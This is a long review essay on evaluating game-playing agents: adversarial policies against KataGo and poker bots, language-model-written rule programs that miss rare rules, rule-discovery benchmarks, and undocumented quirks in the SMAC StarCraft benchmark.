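In tests published up to 2025, no defence withstood an attacker trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues attacked no version of KataGo newer than May 2024, so their results don't establish how well later versions resist such attacks.

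### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack gives a lower bound on how much an opponent can exploit the agent. If an attack fails, the agent may be sound or the attacker may have missed its weaknesses, so the failure doesn't give an upper bound.

An attacker learns little if it never wins. Timbers and colleagues could exploit a chess agent after 50,000 steps of its training, but not after 100,000 or more. They think the attacker failed against the longer-trained agent because it never found a first win. Even with full training, the agent couldn't beat the stronger settings of the chess engine Stockfish, so better opponents almost certainly existed.

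Training in stages can solve this problem. In Go, Timbers and colleagues compared two agents that had learned to evaluate positions differently. One won only 23% of the games between them but seemed harder to exploit. The attacker won about 20% of its games against this agent and about 40% against the other. Both figures are below half, so neither sets a useful bound on exploitability. The researchers then started training the attacker against an agent that hardly searched, and increased the search in steps to the full 800 simulations. They report that this raised the win rate to around 90%, but Wang and colleagues read the published results as 90% against an agent without search and 65% against one with 800 simulations. On either reading, these agents were much more exploitable than the first attacks suggested.

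Restricting the attacker's actions can also hide a weakness. One of the poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested had planned only for folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Local best response lost 536 units per hand when it was limited to the same four actions, although an exact best response with those actions would have won 90. It won 2,403 when it could use 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds. A more general attacker isn't necessarily better. The trained attacker of Timbers and colleagues won 1,259 units per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, less than a third of the 4,020 that local best response, a much simpler poker method, had won from the original.

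In the nine-round contest in Go, three defenders seemed to resist the attackers trained against them. The final attacker later beat all three, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these defenders were no more robust than the last one, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

A failed attack is more informative if the same method, with the same amount of training, has beaten comparable agents. Rubin's comparison has this strength, because the attack that struggled against the search agents had already beaten ByteRL 90% of the time. But the attack was designed for an agent that doesn't search, so it may work better against ByteRL than against the search agents for that reason.

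### Whether real opponents could do the same

One objection is that real opponents don't get to play thousands or millions of training games against a frozen copy of an agent. Timbers and colleagues raise this point themselves, and write that it may be reasonable to give more weight to an agent's results in ordinary matches if opponents have little access to the agent.

This access is available for some agents, however. KataGo and ByteRL's trained weights are free to download. Haluška and Schmid chose not to use ByteRL's weights and relied on methods that only require observing how the agent plays.

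The strongest reply is that people can carry out the circular-group attack without a computer's help. One member of Wang's team, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying records of the attacker's games. On a public Go server, this player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that had no connection to the researchers. The player won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Once one attacker had gone through the extensive training, a person could learn its strategy from a small number of games.

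The attacker's strategy also works against other programs, though much less often without adaptation. With no further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which is still notable for an attacker that loses to amateurs. People adapted the strategy better, and Wang and colleagues report that human players have used it successfully against both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

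The objection still has some force. People had played and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before their attack. Even a great deal of ordinary play apparently did not reveal it. The evidence from Go may also not carry over to other games. Neither card-game study shows that a person could learn the attack on ByteRL, or that it works against other agents. The attack depends on knowing 32 particular card pools, so it might be hard to use anywhere else.

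A developer could also keep updating the agent while attackers probe it, so that they never face the same version for long. Tseng and colleagues suggested this defence but did not test it. Keeping the program private offers limited protection. FineArt is closed-source, but human players beat it with a strategy that researchers had discovered by attacking KataGo.

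## Agents that plan with incomplete rules

KataGo lost to trained attackers even though it planned with the correct rules. Other agents plan with a model that is missing one of the game's rules. More search doesn't make up for the missing rule, because every continuation the agent examines comes from the same faulty model.

### How a written rulebook becomes a player

A code world model is a game's rules written as a program by a language model. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built agents around such programs for ten two-player games, four of which they created for the study. The process has five steps:

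1. Random players play five complete games, and the software records every position, move and result.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives these records and the rules in English. It writes the rules as Python functions.
3. The software turns each recorded move into a test of whether the program produces the same next position, legal moves and score. The share of tests that the program passes is its transition accuracy.
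4. If a test fails, the language model sees the error message and revises the code. This continues until every test passes or the language model has used up its 500 attempts.
5. To choose a move in a real game, a planner uses the finished program to simulate 1,000 continuations. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, spends most of its simulations on moves that have done well so far.

In card games, the language model also writes a function that proposes hidden cards consistent with what the player has seen. The language model only has to translate the rules, and the playing strength comes from the search.

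### Scores against three opponents

Lehrach and colleagues tested each agent in 100 games per seat against three opponents: a random player, Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, and a player that used the same search as the agent but planned with the game's true code. They report that their agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games. The table covers the five games without hidden information, averaging both seats and counting draws as half a win. The accuracy figures come from a separate set of test games.

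| Game | Transition accuracy (%) | Against random (%) | Against search with the true rules (%) | Wins over Gemini by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 99.93 | 98.0 | 7.5 | 200 of 200 |
| Connect Four | 100 | 100 | 48.5 | 3 of 200 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 93.0 | 50.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | 100 | 100 | 62.5 | 0 of 182 |
| Small chess-like game | 100 | 100 | 51.8 | 189 of 200 |

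The backgammon agent won 98% of its games against the random player but only 7.5% against the planner with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as "similarly good", which fits the other four games but not this one. The backgammon programs were also the only ones with errors in the test games, about seven in every 10,000 moves, but these figures don't show whether the errors caused the losses.

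The results against Gemini are also hard to interpret, because many of the wins were forfeits. A player forfeits by naming an illegal move, and players don't get a list of legal ones. Every win over Gemini in backgammon was a forfeit. In gin rummy, Gemini forfeited at least 99% of its games, so the agent won even though its code passed only about 75% of the separate tests. The same agent forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against the planner with the true rules, and lost slightly more games than it won against random play.

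In another experiment, the researchers replaced the search with PPO, the learning algorithm that several earlier studies used. The PPO agents practised inside the language model's program against a random opponent, and the researchers kept whichever agent beat that opponent most often. In Connect Four, where the program made no errors in testing, the chosen agents won at least 99% of their games against random play but lost every game to both planners. The win rate against a random player didn't show that the agents played weakly even though the rules they practised with were right.

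### Small games where the check works

Aguilar Martín found that a program that passes every test on random games is usually good enough to plan with when the game is small and has complete written rules. Two language models each wrote five programs for each of three games, which were a larger tic-tac-toe, the small chess-like game and a board game called Trike. Of these 30 programs, 23 passed every test, and all 23 agreed with the true rules almost everywhere the planner reached, falling short by at most 0.8 percentage points. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared a program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner.

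Random play in these games seems to bring up every rule that matters. The check can fail only if a game has a rule that seldom comes up in random play but often comes up between good players, and such rules were hard to find. Aguilar Martín tried six extra rules in Connect Four and the chess-like game, and the four that strongly affected good play also decided at least 12% of random games.

### A rule that matters at move 100

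Aguilar Martín therefore designed a rule with the right properties. In the chess-like game, each side tries to capture the other's general on a five-by-five board. The game is normally a draw if both generals survive 100 moves, counting both players' moves. Under the added rule, the player with more pieces at that point wins.

The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Planners protect their generals better, so their games last longer. Aguilar Martín estimates that the rule decides about half of games between planners. This is probably too high, because the rule can decide only games that reach move 100, and in the study 43% of games did so in one test and 27.5% in another. The rule still matters far more often in good play than in random play.

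The main experiment used hand-written code, so a language model's other mistakes couldn't affect the result. One agent planned with a version of the game that lacked the rule. Its opponent planned with the true rules, and both used the same search with 600 simulations per move. For comparison, two agents with the true rules also played each other. The table includes these 4,800 games and a second experiment, in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote the agent's code.

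| Agent's code | Games | Win rate against a planner with the true rules (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, complete | 2,400 | 49.5 | 47.5–51.5 |
| Hand-written, rule missing | 2,400 | 40.4 | 38.4–42.4 |
| Language model, complete rules | 2,400 | 47.1 | 45.1–49.1 |
| Language model, rule missing | 1,080 | 34.5 | 31.7–37.4 |

Leaving out the rule lowered the hand-written agent's win rate by 9.1 percentage points. Comparing the two sets of games seed by seed gives an interval of 6.5 to 11.7 points, although the drop ranged from 0 to 19 points on individual seeds. The agents alternated who moved first, so a win rate of 40.4% means the hand-written agent's exploitability is at least about 0.1. The true figure may be higher, because the opponent had no information about the missing rule and did not try to steer games towards move 100.

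In the second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a description that omitted the rule. Each program had its own sample of about 40 random games, which served as both examples and test. Nine programs reached 100% accuracy, and none of their samples contained a game decided by the missing rule. Ten other samples contained such a game, and their programs failed because they couldn't reproduce its result. The last program got the ordinary rules wrong.

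Agents using the nine programs that passed did 15.4 points worse than the fair baseline on the same seeds. All 20 programs written from complete rules passed, and agents using them did 2.4 points worse. Small translation errors can therefore explain some of the gap between 15.4 and 9.1 points, but probably not all of it.

### The chance that random games miss a rule

Suppose that a rule comes up in a share r of random games. One game fails to show it with probability 1 − r. If the games are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that N games all miss the rule is

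P(miss) = (1 − r)^N.

With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, the chance that a sample misses the rule is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 0.36. In the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, ten of the 20 samples missed it. The formula predicts about seven, and the difference could easily be due to luck. To reduce the chance to 5%, the tester needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9747 ≈ 117 games. For any rare rule, the tester needs roughly 3 ÷ r games.

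Aguilar Martín changed how often the rule came up by moving the point at which the game stops.

| Game stops at move | Random games decided by the rule (%) | Chance that 40 games miss it (%) | Games needed to cut this to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 27 |
| 80 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 52 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 35.8 | 117 |
| 120 | 1.1 | 63.4 | about 260 |
| 140 | 0.7 | 76.5 | about 450 |

Only new games count towards N, so running the same 40 games through the program again does not change the chance of missing the rule. The formula applies to any learner, human or machine, because a sample that never shows the rule is equally consistent with versions of the game that have it and versions that don't. In that case, the learner can favour the right version only by using the written rules or prior knowledge.

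Aguilar Martín's danger law multiplies the chance of missing a rule by the loss from not having it, which gives the expected loss. For a 40-game check and a loss of 9.1 points, the expected loss is about 3.3 points. To apply the law to rarer rules, Aguilar Martín assumes that the loss from a missing rule stays the same, and there is some evidence for this. When the stopping point moved from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44.2% to 6.7%, while the share of planners' games that reached it showed no clear change. But the loss from a missing rule could still vary with the stopping point, and only the chance of a miss is exact.

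### Attempts to teach the rule by example

If a sample does show the rule, a program without it fails the check, and the language model can then try to work out what is missing. Aguilar Martín had two GPT-5.4 models write 120 programs from samples of 40, 120 or 200 random games, with new games after each revision. All 120 programs lacked the rule, although a sample of 200 games has only a 0.6% chance of not showing it.

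The test software was part of the problem, because it cut off error messages after 200 characters and never included the correct result. Aguilar Martín fixed this and repeated the experiment 12 times, but all 12 programs still lacked the rule. Nine reached about 99.9% accuracy, with errors only in the games that the rule decided.

Examples chosen to demonstrate the rule didn't help either. With 54 examples from real games, both models' programs stopped at 95.9% accuracy. With 120 artificial positions, the larger model broke code that had been correct, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Once the written description included the rule, the smaller model coded it correctly on the first attempt. Each of these conditions used only one program per model and at most 40 test games, so the win rates mean little on their own. The finding that no repair produced the missing rule is more reliable.

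This may reflect how language models treat instructions more than what they can infer. The incomplete description counted a game that reached move 100 as a draw, which the examples contradicted. In a small follow-up test, Claude Sonnet looked at the mismatched results and concluded that its draw "already matched the specification".

Later evidence shows that examples can sometimes repair a program, and success seems to depend on the form of the missing rule. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) moved the experiment to simulated control tasks, such as steering a cart along a track with a wall that the instructions don't mention. In the cart task and a similar pendulum task, GPT-5 models wrote the exact missing rule in 105 of the 111 attempts whose samples included it. When the missing rule covered a region of a plane, such as a disc, these models and a second family of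 models failed in all 156 attempts.

### A limit on what a faulty model can cost

Aguilar Martín also proves an upper limit on the damage. Let W(M) be an agent's expected win rate when it plans with the true rules, and W(M′) its win rate with a faulty model. Let q be the probability that its planning consults the faulty part of the model at least once during a game. Then, against any fixed opponent,

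|W(M) − W(M′)| ≤ q.

The same reasoning applies to positions that an opponent rarely reaches. If the agent plays with the same seeds under each model, the games are identical until the planner queries its model on a position where the models' outputs differ. Only the share q of games that reach such a query can have different results, and each changes the win count by at most one.

The planner also consults its model about positions that it only simulates, so q can be much larger than the share of games that reach the faulty part. In the chess-like game, the planner finishes each simulation with random moves, and the missing rule decides about 2.5% of random games. With 600 simulations, the planner almost certainly consults the faulty part before its first move. That puts q close to 1, so the limit is almost useless for this agent. It would be more useful for a planner that searches only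 a few moves ahead.

### What a random opponent would reveal

These experiments show that a program can pass an accuracy test on random games and still lose to a planner with the true rules. The same sampling argument suggests that a high win rate against a random opponent can hide a missing rule, but Aguilar Martín never tested this directly by playing the agent without the rule against a random player under the added rule.

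The inference is plausible for the chess-like game. A planner without the added rule beat random play in the original game without losing, and Lehrach and colleagues' agent won all 200 of its games. If an agent captures a random player's general well before move 100, the missing rule never affects the result. Even if the game lasts that long, the agent will probably have more pieces and win under a rule it doesn't know. We can't confirm this from the 2.5% figure, because it describes games between two random players, and the share could be quite different when only one plays at random.

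Beacon, another of Aguilar Martín's games, allows an exact answer. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and knows only their own. The players take turns until each has made eight moves. On every turn, one of two moves is safe and the other loses at once. The safe move depends on the player's type and how many moves they have made, so anyone who sees it can work out the type. After the last move, each player guesses the other's type. If only one player guesses correctly, that player wins. Otherwise, the game is a draw.

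Aguilar Martín wrote a program that infers the opponent's type correctly until the final guess, when it reverses the answer. Two random players reach that point once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) games. The program passed all 8,156 comparisons in a check of 2,000 random games. An agent using it then lost all 1,200 games against an agent with the correct program, while two agents with the correct program always drew.

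Under the rules of Beacon, a random player would make eight safe moves in a row only once in 256 games, so the faulty agent would win the other 255 before anyone has to guess. In the remaining game, the agent would guess wrong and either lose or draw, depending on the random player's guess. Its expected win rate is 99.7%, compared with 99.9% for a correct agent. It would lose about one game in 512, so a tester who played 100 games would have an 82% chance of seeing no losses. Beacon is an artificial game built to produce this failure, but it shows that an agent can beat a random player almost every time and still lose every game to a competent one.

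Comparing an agent with a weak baseline can also reveal a missing rule. In the control tasks, Aguilar Martín compared the planner's score with that of random actions. One task was to cross a plane with patches that freeze whatever enters them. A planner whose rules left out the patches scored worse than random actions on all 100 seeds. The task has no opponent whose mistakes could end the episode early, and the planner's route led straight into a patch. The comparison was a less reliable warning in the cart and pendulum tasks, where the advantage of random actions came mostly from occasional high scores.

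### Checks that look beyond random games

Testers can catch errors in rare rules more easily by including games between good players. In Beacon, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between planners that used the correct program. The check then found four errors and rejected the faulty program. This method requires a trusted version of the game to generate moves and correct answers, and a developer may not have one. Lehrach and colleagues also mixed random players with planners in their separate test games, but they used those games to measure accuracy after the code was finished.

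*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that doesn't need a trusted version. The check plays 100 random games to look for crashes and inconsistencies, then runs about five scenarios that a language model wrote from the game's description, including special cases such as a limit on the number of turns. Such a scenario could test the move-100 rule without waiting for a random game to reach it. But if the description omits the rule, the scenarios probably won't test it.

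### Benchmarks that hide the rules

Two benchmarks from 2026 withhold the rules to test whether an agent can discover them. One of them, *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), has 70 text games that hide both the rules and the goal. The player sees a short string of characters and presses single keys to change it. To win, the player must complete every level with a limited number of steps and lives. Many games also have a practice mode for experiments. In one game, the normal bridge is too short to finish the level, so the player has to discover that standing on a particular symbol triples its length.

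The main score is the number of games won. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. At least one person won each game on their first attempt, so all the games are solvable, but this doesn't measure how a typical person would do. Most models played each game only once, so small differences between their scores mean little.

When Battleday and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and goal, without strategy advice, its wins rose from 18 to 69. It could plan well enough once it had the rules, so nearly all of its earlier failures came from not knowing them. A win rate is better evidence of whether a player knows the rules in these games than in a match against a random player, because a level can require the player to use a hidden rule. It is still weak evidence about any rule that the levels don't require.

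*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents improve when they replay a game. Its 20 text games have unfamiliar or misleading rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard does not. An agent plays each ordinary game five times and each difficult one ten times, usually with some record of its earlier attempts. The researchers fixed one seed per game and ran three separate trials.

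They report four measures on a normalised scale. Max is the best score in each trial, averaged over trials. Mean is the average score over all attempts. Learning gain is the average score on the last two or three attempts minus the average on the first two or three. Learning slope is the average change in score per attempt, estimated by fitting a straight line to the scores.

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
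|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores of these models, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved more. The human figures come from the best of 21 to 30 participants in each game, chosen by top score, so the comparison favours people. The agent without memory did not improve, which suggests the other agents' gains came from experience.

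A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has the rules wrong. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests. It then gave rooms to the first guests without planning ahead, and a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. In another game, an agent did get a rule wrong. After one combination of ingredients failed, it wrote itself a rule against many combinations it hadn't tested, including one that would have worked.

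An agent can also score well by remembering a successful move without understanding it. To test for this, Li and colleagues changed the characters, objects or layout between attempts but kept the underlying rules. Claude Opus 5's learning slope fell only from 4.10 to 3.51, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.90 to 2.23. Some agents kept choosing the menu position that had worked before, even though the menu had changed.

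## Benchmarks whose rules were not what readers assumed

Readers of a benchmark score can misjudge a result because they don't know a rule, just as the agents in the previous section lost games because their model of the game lacked one. In a widely used benchmark based on *StarCraft II*, readers have believed that a team of agents beat a strong opponent, although the opponent did very little. Readers have also thought that a Go agent blundered, although it would have won under the scoring they had in mind.

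### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark for agents that have to cooperate. Each game starts with two small armies close together, and players don't gather resources, build a base or raise an army as they would in a normal game of *StarCraft II*. On one side, a separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is within a fixed distance of that unit. The team wins if it destroys every enemy unit before time runs out.

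The 14 standard scenarios differ in their units and terrain, and most of their names give the line-up. In 3s5z, each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots. In 5m_vs_6m, five Marines face six. Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps, played 32 test battles and recorded the share the team won.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* states that the game's built-in AI commands the enemy army at level 7, "very difficult", and its guidelines tell other researchers not to change the level or edit the map files. A reader would naturally conclude that a team with a 95% win rate has beaten one of the game's stronger computer players. The very_hard bot in *AlphaStar Unplugged* has the same label, but it plays whole games, including the economy.

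### An opponent that gives no orders

Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) built *SMAClite*, an open-source imitation of SMAC, so they had to work out how SMAC's enemy units behaved. The units' behaviour seemed too simple for a "very difficult" AI. The researchers ran two tests in three scenarios, MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor, using a team that chose its actions at random.

The first test kept the random seed the same and changed the AI's difficulty level. The enemy units behaved identically at every level, and the team's rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. The second test removed the AI player from the game, so nobody controlled the enemy units. Neither the units' behaviour nor the rewards changed.

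Michalski and colleagues are "reasonably certain" that the AI never gives the enemy units an order in SMAC. The units' only order, from a script in each map file, is to "attack-move" to a point, usually where the agents' units start. A unit with this order walks towards the point and attacks whatever it meets on the way.

The fixed seed makes this strong evidence, because even a small change in the enemy's orders would probably have altered the rewards. But the tests covered only three of the 14 scenarios, and a team that acts at random may lose too quickly to trigger everything an AI can do. The AI could still intervene during a long chase, for example, though this is unlikely because the script explains the enemy's behaviour without any AI. In the researchers' imitation, where the enemy has only this one order, the ranking of learning algorithms was also largely the same as in SMAC.

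One sentence in the original paper suggests the opposite. After giving the difficulty level, Samvelyan and colleagues write that their experiments, "however", suggest that the setting "does significantly impact" how the built-in AI handles its units. The "however" would make more sense if the sentence said "does not", so the word "not" may be missing. This is only a guess, but the paper gives no measurements to support the sentence as printed.

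An enemy without a commander can still be hard to beat. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a scripted team whose units all attack the nearest enemy until it dies. This team won 90% of its battles in 2s3z, where the armies are equal, but no battles in nine of the 14 scenarios. In corridor, for instance, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings and must block a narrow passage to avoid being surrounded. The difficulty comes from the line-up and the terrain, and the "very difficult" setting seems to add nothing.

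### Winning without watching the battle

In SMAC, the same units start in the same places every time. If the battle also unfolded the same way every time, a team could win by memorising a sequence of actions. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works by training policies that saw only the current time step and the identity of the unit they controlled. For comparison, they trained ordinary policies that also saw nearby allies and enemies. They used MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and QMIX, which combines the agents' separate estimates of how good their actions are into one estimate for the team.

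Ellis and colleagues plot their win rates as curves, so the table's last column describes their results in words. The two columns of figures come from Samvelyan and colleagues' 2019 tests and give a rough idea of how hard each scenario is. Those tests used an older training setup, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the last column.

| Scenario | Scripted team, 2019 (%) | QMIX with observations, 2019 (%) | Policy that sees only time and identity |
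|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 90 | 99 | As good as with observations |
| 1c3s5z | 81 | 97 | As good as with observations |
| 3s5z | 42 | 97 | As good as with observations |
| bane_vs_bane | 43 | 85 | As good as with observations |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0 | 49 | High win rate, but well below that with observations |
| MMM2 | 0 | 69 | Good with QMIX |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 0 | 58 | Good with QMIX, learned nothing with MAPPO |
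| 5m_vs_6m | 0 | 70 | No good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0 | 2 | No good policy |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 3 | No good policy |
| corridor | 0 | 1 | No good policy |

Ellis and colleagues found only four scenarios, including 5m_vs_6m but not 3s5z, in which neither algorithm could learn a good policy from the time and each agent's identity alone. A high win rate in 5m_vs_6m is therefore better evidence that a team reacts to the enemy than a high win rate in 3s5z is.

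The restricted policies still got a little information about the battle. SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it can take, and attacking an enemy is on the list only if that enemy is within range. A policy that always prefers to attack will therefore wait until an enemy is in range, even though it can't see the enemy. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the list has this kind of effect, and they removed it from one part of their new benchmark. Their results show that many scenarios require very little observation, but not that they require none.

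A second test supports this conclusion. QMIX learns to estimate the team's future reward from the state of the battle. Ellis and colleagues trained another network to reproduce those estimates, once with all the information about the units and once with none. In the SMAC scenarios they tested, hiding the information raised the typical error by at most 7% of the average estimate, so the time step alone was almost enough to predict how well the team would do.

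The new benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes the unit types and starting positions for each battle. Policies that saw only the timestep and agent ID could not learn to play well on any of its maps, and hiding the information about the units raised the prediction error by at least 12%.

These results show that a team could reach a high win rate in several SMAC scenarios without using what its agents see, so the win rate alone can't show that the agents have learned to respond to one another and to the enemy. The results don't show that ordinary SMAC agents ignore what they see. Comparisons between algorithms are less affected, because every algorithm faces the same opponent in the same scenarios. If one team wins more often than another after the same amount of training, its algorithm probably learned the task better, even if the task was simpler than the paper implied.

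### A reward that did not match its description

Michalski and colleagues found another discrepancy, this time in how SMAC rewards agents during training. Samvelyan and colleagues describe a reward for damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for winning. The code calculates damage by subtracting the enemy's new health from its old health. When an enemy unit heals, the result is negative, so the agents lose reward even if they did nothing wrong.

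This matters in MMM2, where each side has a Medivac, a unit that heals others. Michalski and colleagues left the penalty out of their imitation, and three algorithms scored almost 25 there. The same three did best in SMAC, but barely reached 17.5. The researchers suspect that the penalty confuses agents in training, although they did not test this by changing the reward alone. Without the penalty, agents in the imitation also learned to leave the enemy Medivac alive until last, because its healing gave them more damage to inflict. This took their scores past 20, the maximum the designers had intended.

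The researchers also tested agents trained in the imitation on SMAC, without further training. The agents' scores fell by 30% to 78% in five of the six scenarios. In corridor, the score fell from 20.25 to 4.48. Michalski and colleagues emphasise that the agents still scored higher in SMAC than they had at the start of training, so some skill carried over. But the large drops show how much can depend on details. For example, attacks land instantly in the imitation, whereas in *StarCraft II* a unit can dodge during the attack animation. The two programs have the same units, actions and observations, and a short description of the rules could fit both.

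### Which version of the game

SMAC runs on a commercial game, and researchers use different versions of it. *AIR* (Zhou, Zhang and Fan, 2024) used version 4.6.2 "instead of the simpler 4.10". *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used version 4.10 (written there as SC 2.4.10). Both papers report setting the built-in AI to difficulty 7.

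Both papers appeared after Michalski and colleagues' tests. If those tests are right, the papers used the same value for a setting that has no effect and different values for one that probably does. Stating the difficulty level is harmless, but it can mislead readers about the opponent.

Zhou and colleagues warn that results from different versions "are not always comparable", but they don't say how large the difference is. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) used 4.6.2 because SMAC's designers had classified the scenarios by difficulty in that version. The paper says algorithms should rank in much the same order in 4.10, but it does not test this. *RiskQ* (2023) partly tests it, by running the main experiments on version 4.6 and then comparing its algorithm with three others in MMM2 on version 4.10. It reports that the algorithm still performed strongly, but it does not quantify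 the effect of the version, and one scenario can't show whether the ranking would hold in the others.

The missing figure matters for comparing the two recent methods. Until someone runs both on the same version, their win rates don't show which is better. Both papers include an earlier algorithm, RODE, but its results differ between them. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on the older version, RODE won slightly more often than their own method in corridor. Zhu and colleagues report that RODE failed to learn efficient policies on the newer version. Either the version or the way each team tuned and trained RODE could explain this difference.

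Relying on a single benchmark makes these problems worse. Ellis and colleagues cite a review of research on teams of learning agents, *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), which found that papers at leading conferences most commonly used only one benchmark. If that benchmark is SMAC, any misunderstanding about the opponent or the version affects all of a paper's evidence. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by also testing their method on SMACv2 and on an unrelated game about collecting food.

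### The passing attack on KataGo

In Go, the dispute was about how to score dead stones, which their owner could not save if play continued. The Go attack by Timbers and colleagues also depended on dead stones. Human players remove dead stones before counting, but computer Go often uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive. Under these rules, players score a point for each of their stones and for each empty point in a region that touches only their stones. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player.

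Suppose Black holds a corner worth 60 points and White surrounds the other 301 points of the board. White has 55 stones in that area, and Black has ten hopeless stones scattered among them, so the empty points there touch both colours. Human players would remove the ten stones, and White would win by 301 to 60. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the ten stones stay on the board and the empty points around them count for neither player. Black scores 60 for the corner and ten for the stones, and wins by 70 to 55. (The usual compensation for White, about seven points, would not change the winner in either case.) White could have won easily by capturing the ten stones before passing.

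*Pass attack*, a web page by Wang and colleagues, describes an attacker they trained before they found the circular-group attack. The attacker took a corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, and placed weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo gave itself a high chance of winning and passed too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game and gave it the win.

When KataGo played without searching ahead, the attacker won 99% of its games. The network alone plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 professionals. With a search of eight visits per move, KataGo still lost 87.8% of its games, but only to an attacker that could predict its moves exactly. The attack worked up to about eight visits. With more, KataGo's search finds that it would lose if both players passed, so it goes on to capture the stones.

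If the players took each colour equally often, these results put KataGo's exploitability at a minimum of 0.49 without search and 0.38 with eight visits. Both figures apply only under Tromp-Taylor scoring. If human players had scored the published games, KataGo would have won them, and the attack would have revealed no weakness.

### Whether KataGo was playing a different game

Many Go players objected that the attack exploited a scoring convention. They pointed out that KataGo would have won the published games under any rules people use with each other, and that a human opponent who claimed the stray stones were alive would have had to play on. KataGo's main purpose is to help human players, who would find it tedious if the program kept capturing stones everyone knew were dead. On this view, KataGo passed because it had judged the position correctly, and the referee then applied a rule KataGo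 had not been trained to play by.

The last point is partly true. KataGo trained under a modified form of Tromp-Taylor scoring. It did not have to remove dead stones from an area to score it, provided the opponent could never capture the surrounding stones, even if KataGo passed on every turn. If that exception had covered the areas in the published games, KataGo would have lost under a rule that differed from the one it learned.

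One of the researchers replied that the exception did not apply. The stones around KataGo's large area were safe in practice, but they did not meet the strict definition, because the opponent could have captured them if KataGo had kept passing. KataGo trains under several sets of rules, and its network receives the current set as input. The researcher said KataGo would have lost the published games under every ruleset it had ever supported that used area scoring, which counts both stones and surrounded points, as in the example above. At least one critic checked the definition and withdrew the objection.

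The effect of search also supports the researchers. If KataGo had been following different rules, more search would not have changed its move, because it would still have scored the position after two passes as a win. But a small amount of search made it keep playing. The program therefore had the right rule, and its network misjudged positions where the rule mattered. Search could not correct the same mistake in an agent whose model lacked the rule.

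The critics had a stronger case about how much the attack mattered. Positions of this kind probably came up rarely in training, and they look very similar to positions in which passing is safe. The network suggests moves for the search to check, and people seldom run KataGo with as few as eight visits. Teaching the network to recognise these positions might also have used capacity it needed for more common ones. The result was sound evidence about the network, but it didn't show a serious weakness in KataGo as people normally used it, whereas the later circular-group attack did.

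There was also some disagreement about the facts. One participant in the discussion reported that KataGo's developer could reproduce the early pass with the network alone, but not after adding even a little search. The researchers had used their own modified copy of the program, which might explain the discrepancy.

The first announcement could have prevented much of the argument by stating the scoring rule, the exception and the amount of search. The researcher who replied to the critics agreed that the team could have explained the rules better.

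### What a few cases can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The *StarCraft* tests show that a benchmark opponent can still be described as a "very difficult" AI when it probably does nothing. The dispute over KataGo shows that people who know a game well can disagree about who won because they assume different scoring rules.

These cases can't show how common such problems are. Michalski and colleagues looked into SMAC's opponent because its behaviour seemed suspicious. Wang and colleagues trained a program to find positions that KataGo handled badly. Researchers are also more likely to write up an audit that finds a fault than one that finds nothing. The published cases could look much the same even if most benchmarks had accurately described rules.

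A benchmark's popularity also doesn't show how often such faults occur. Ellis and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of SMAC, so a fault in it may affect many papers, but it would still be only one faulty benchmark.

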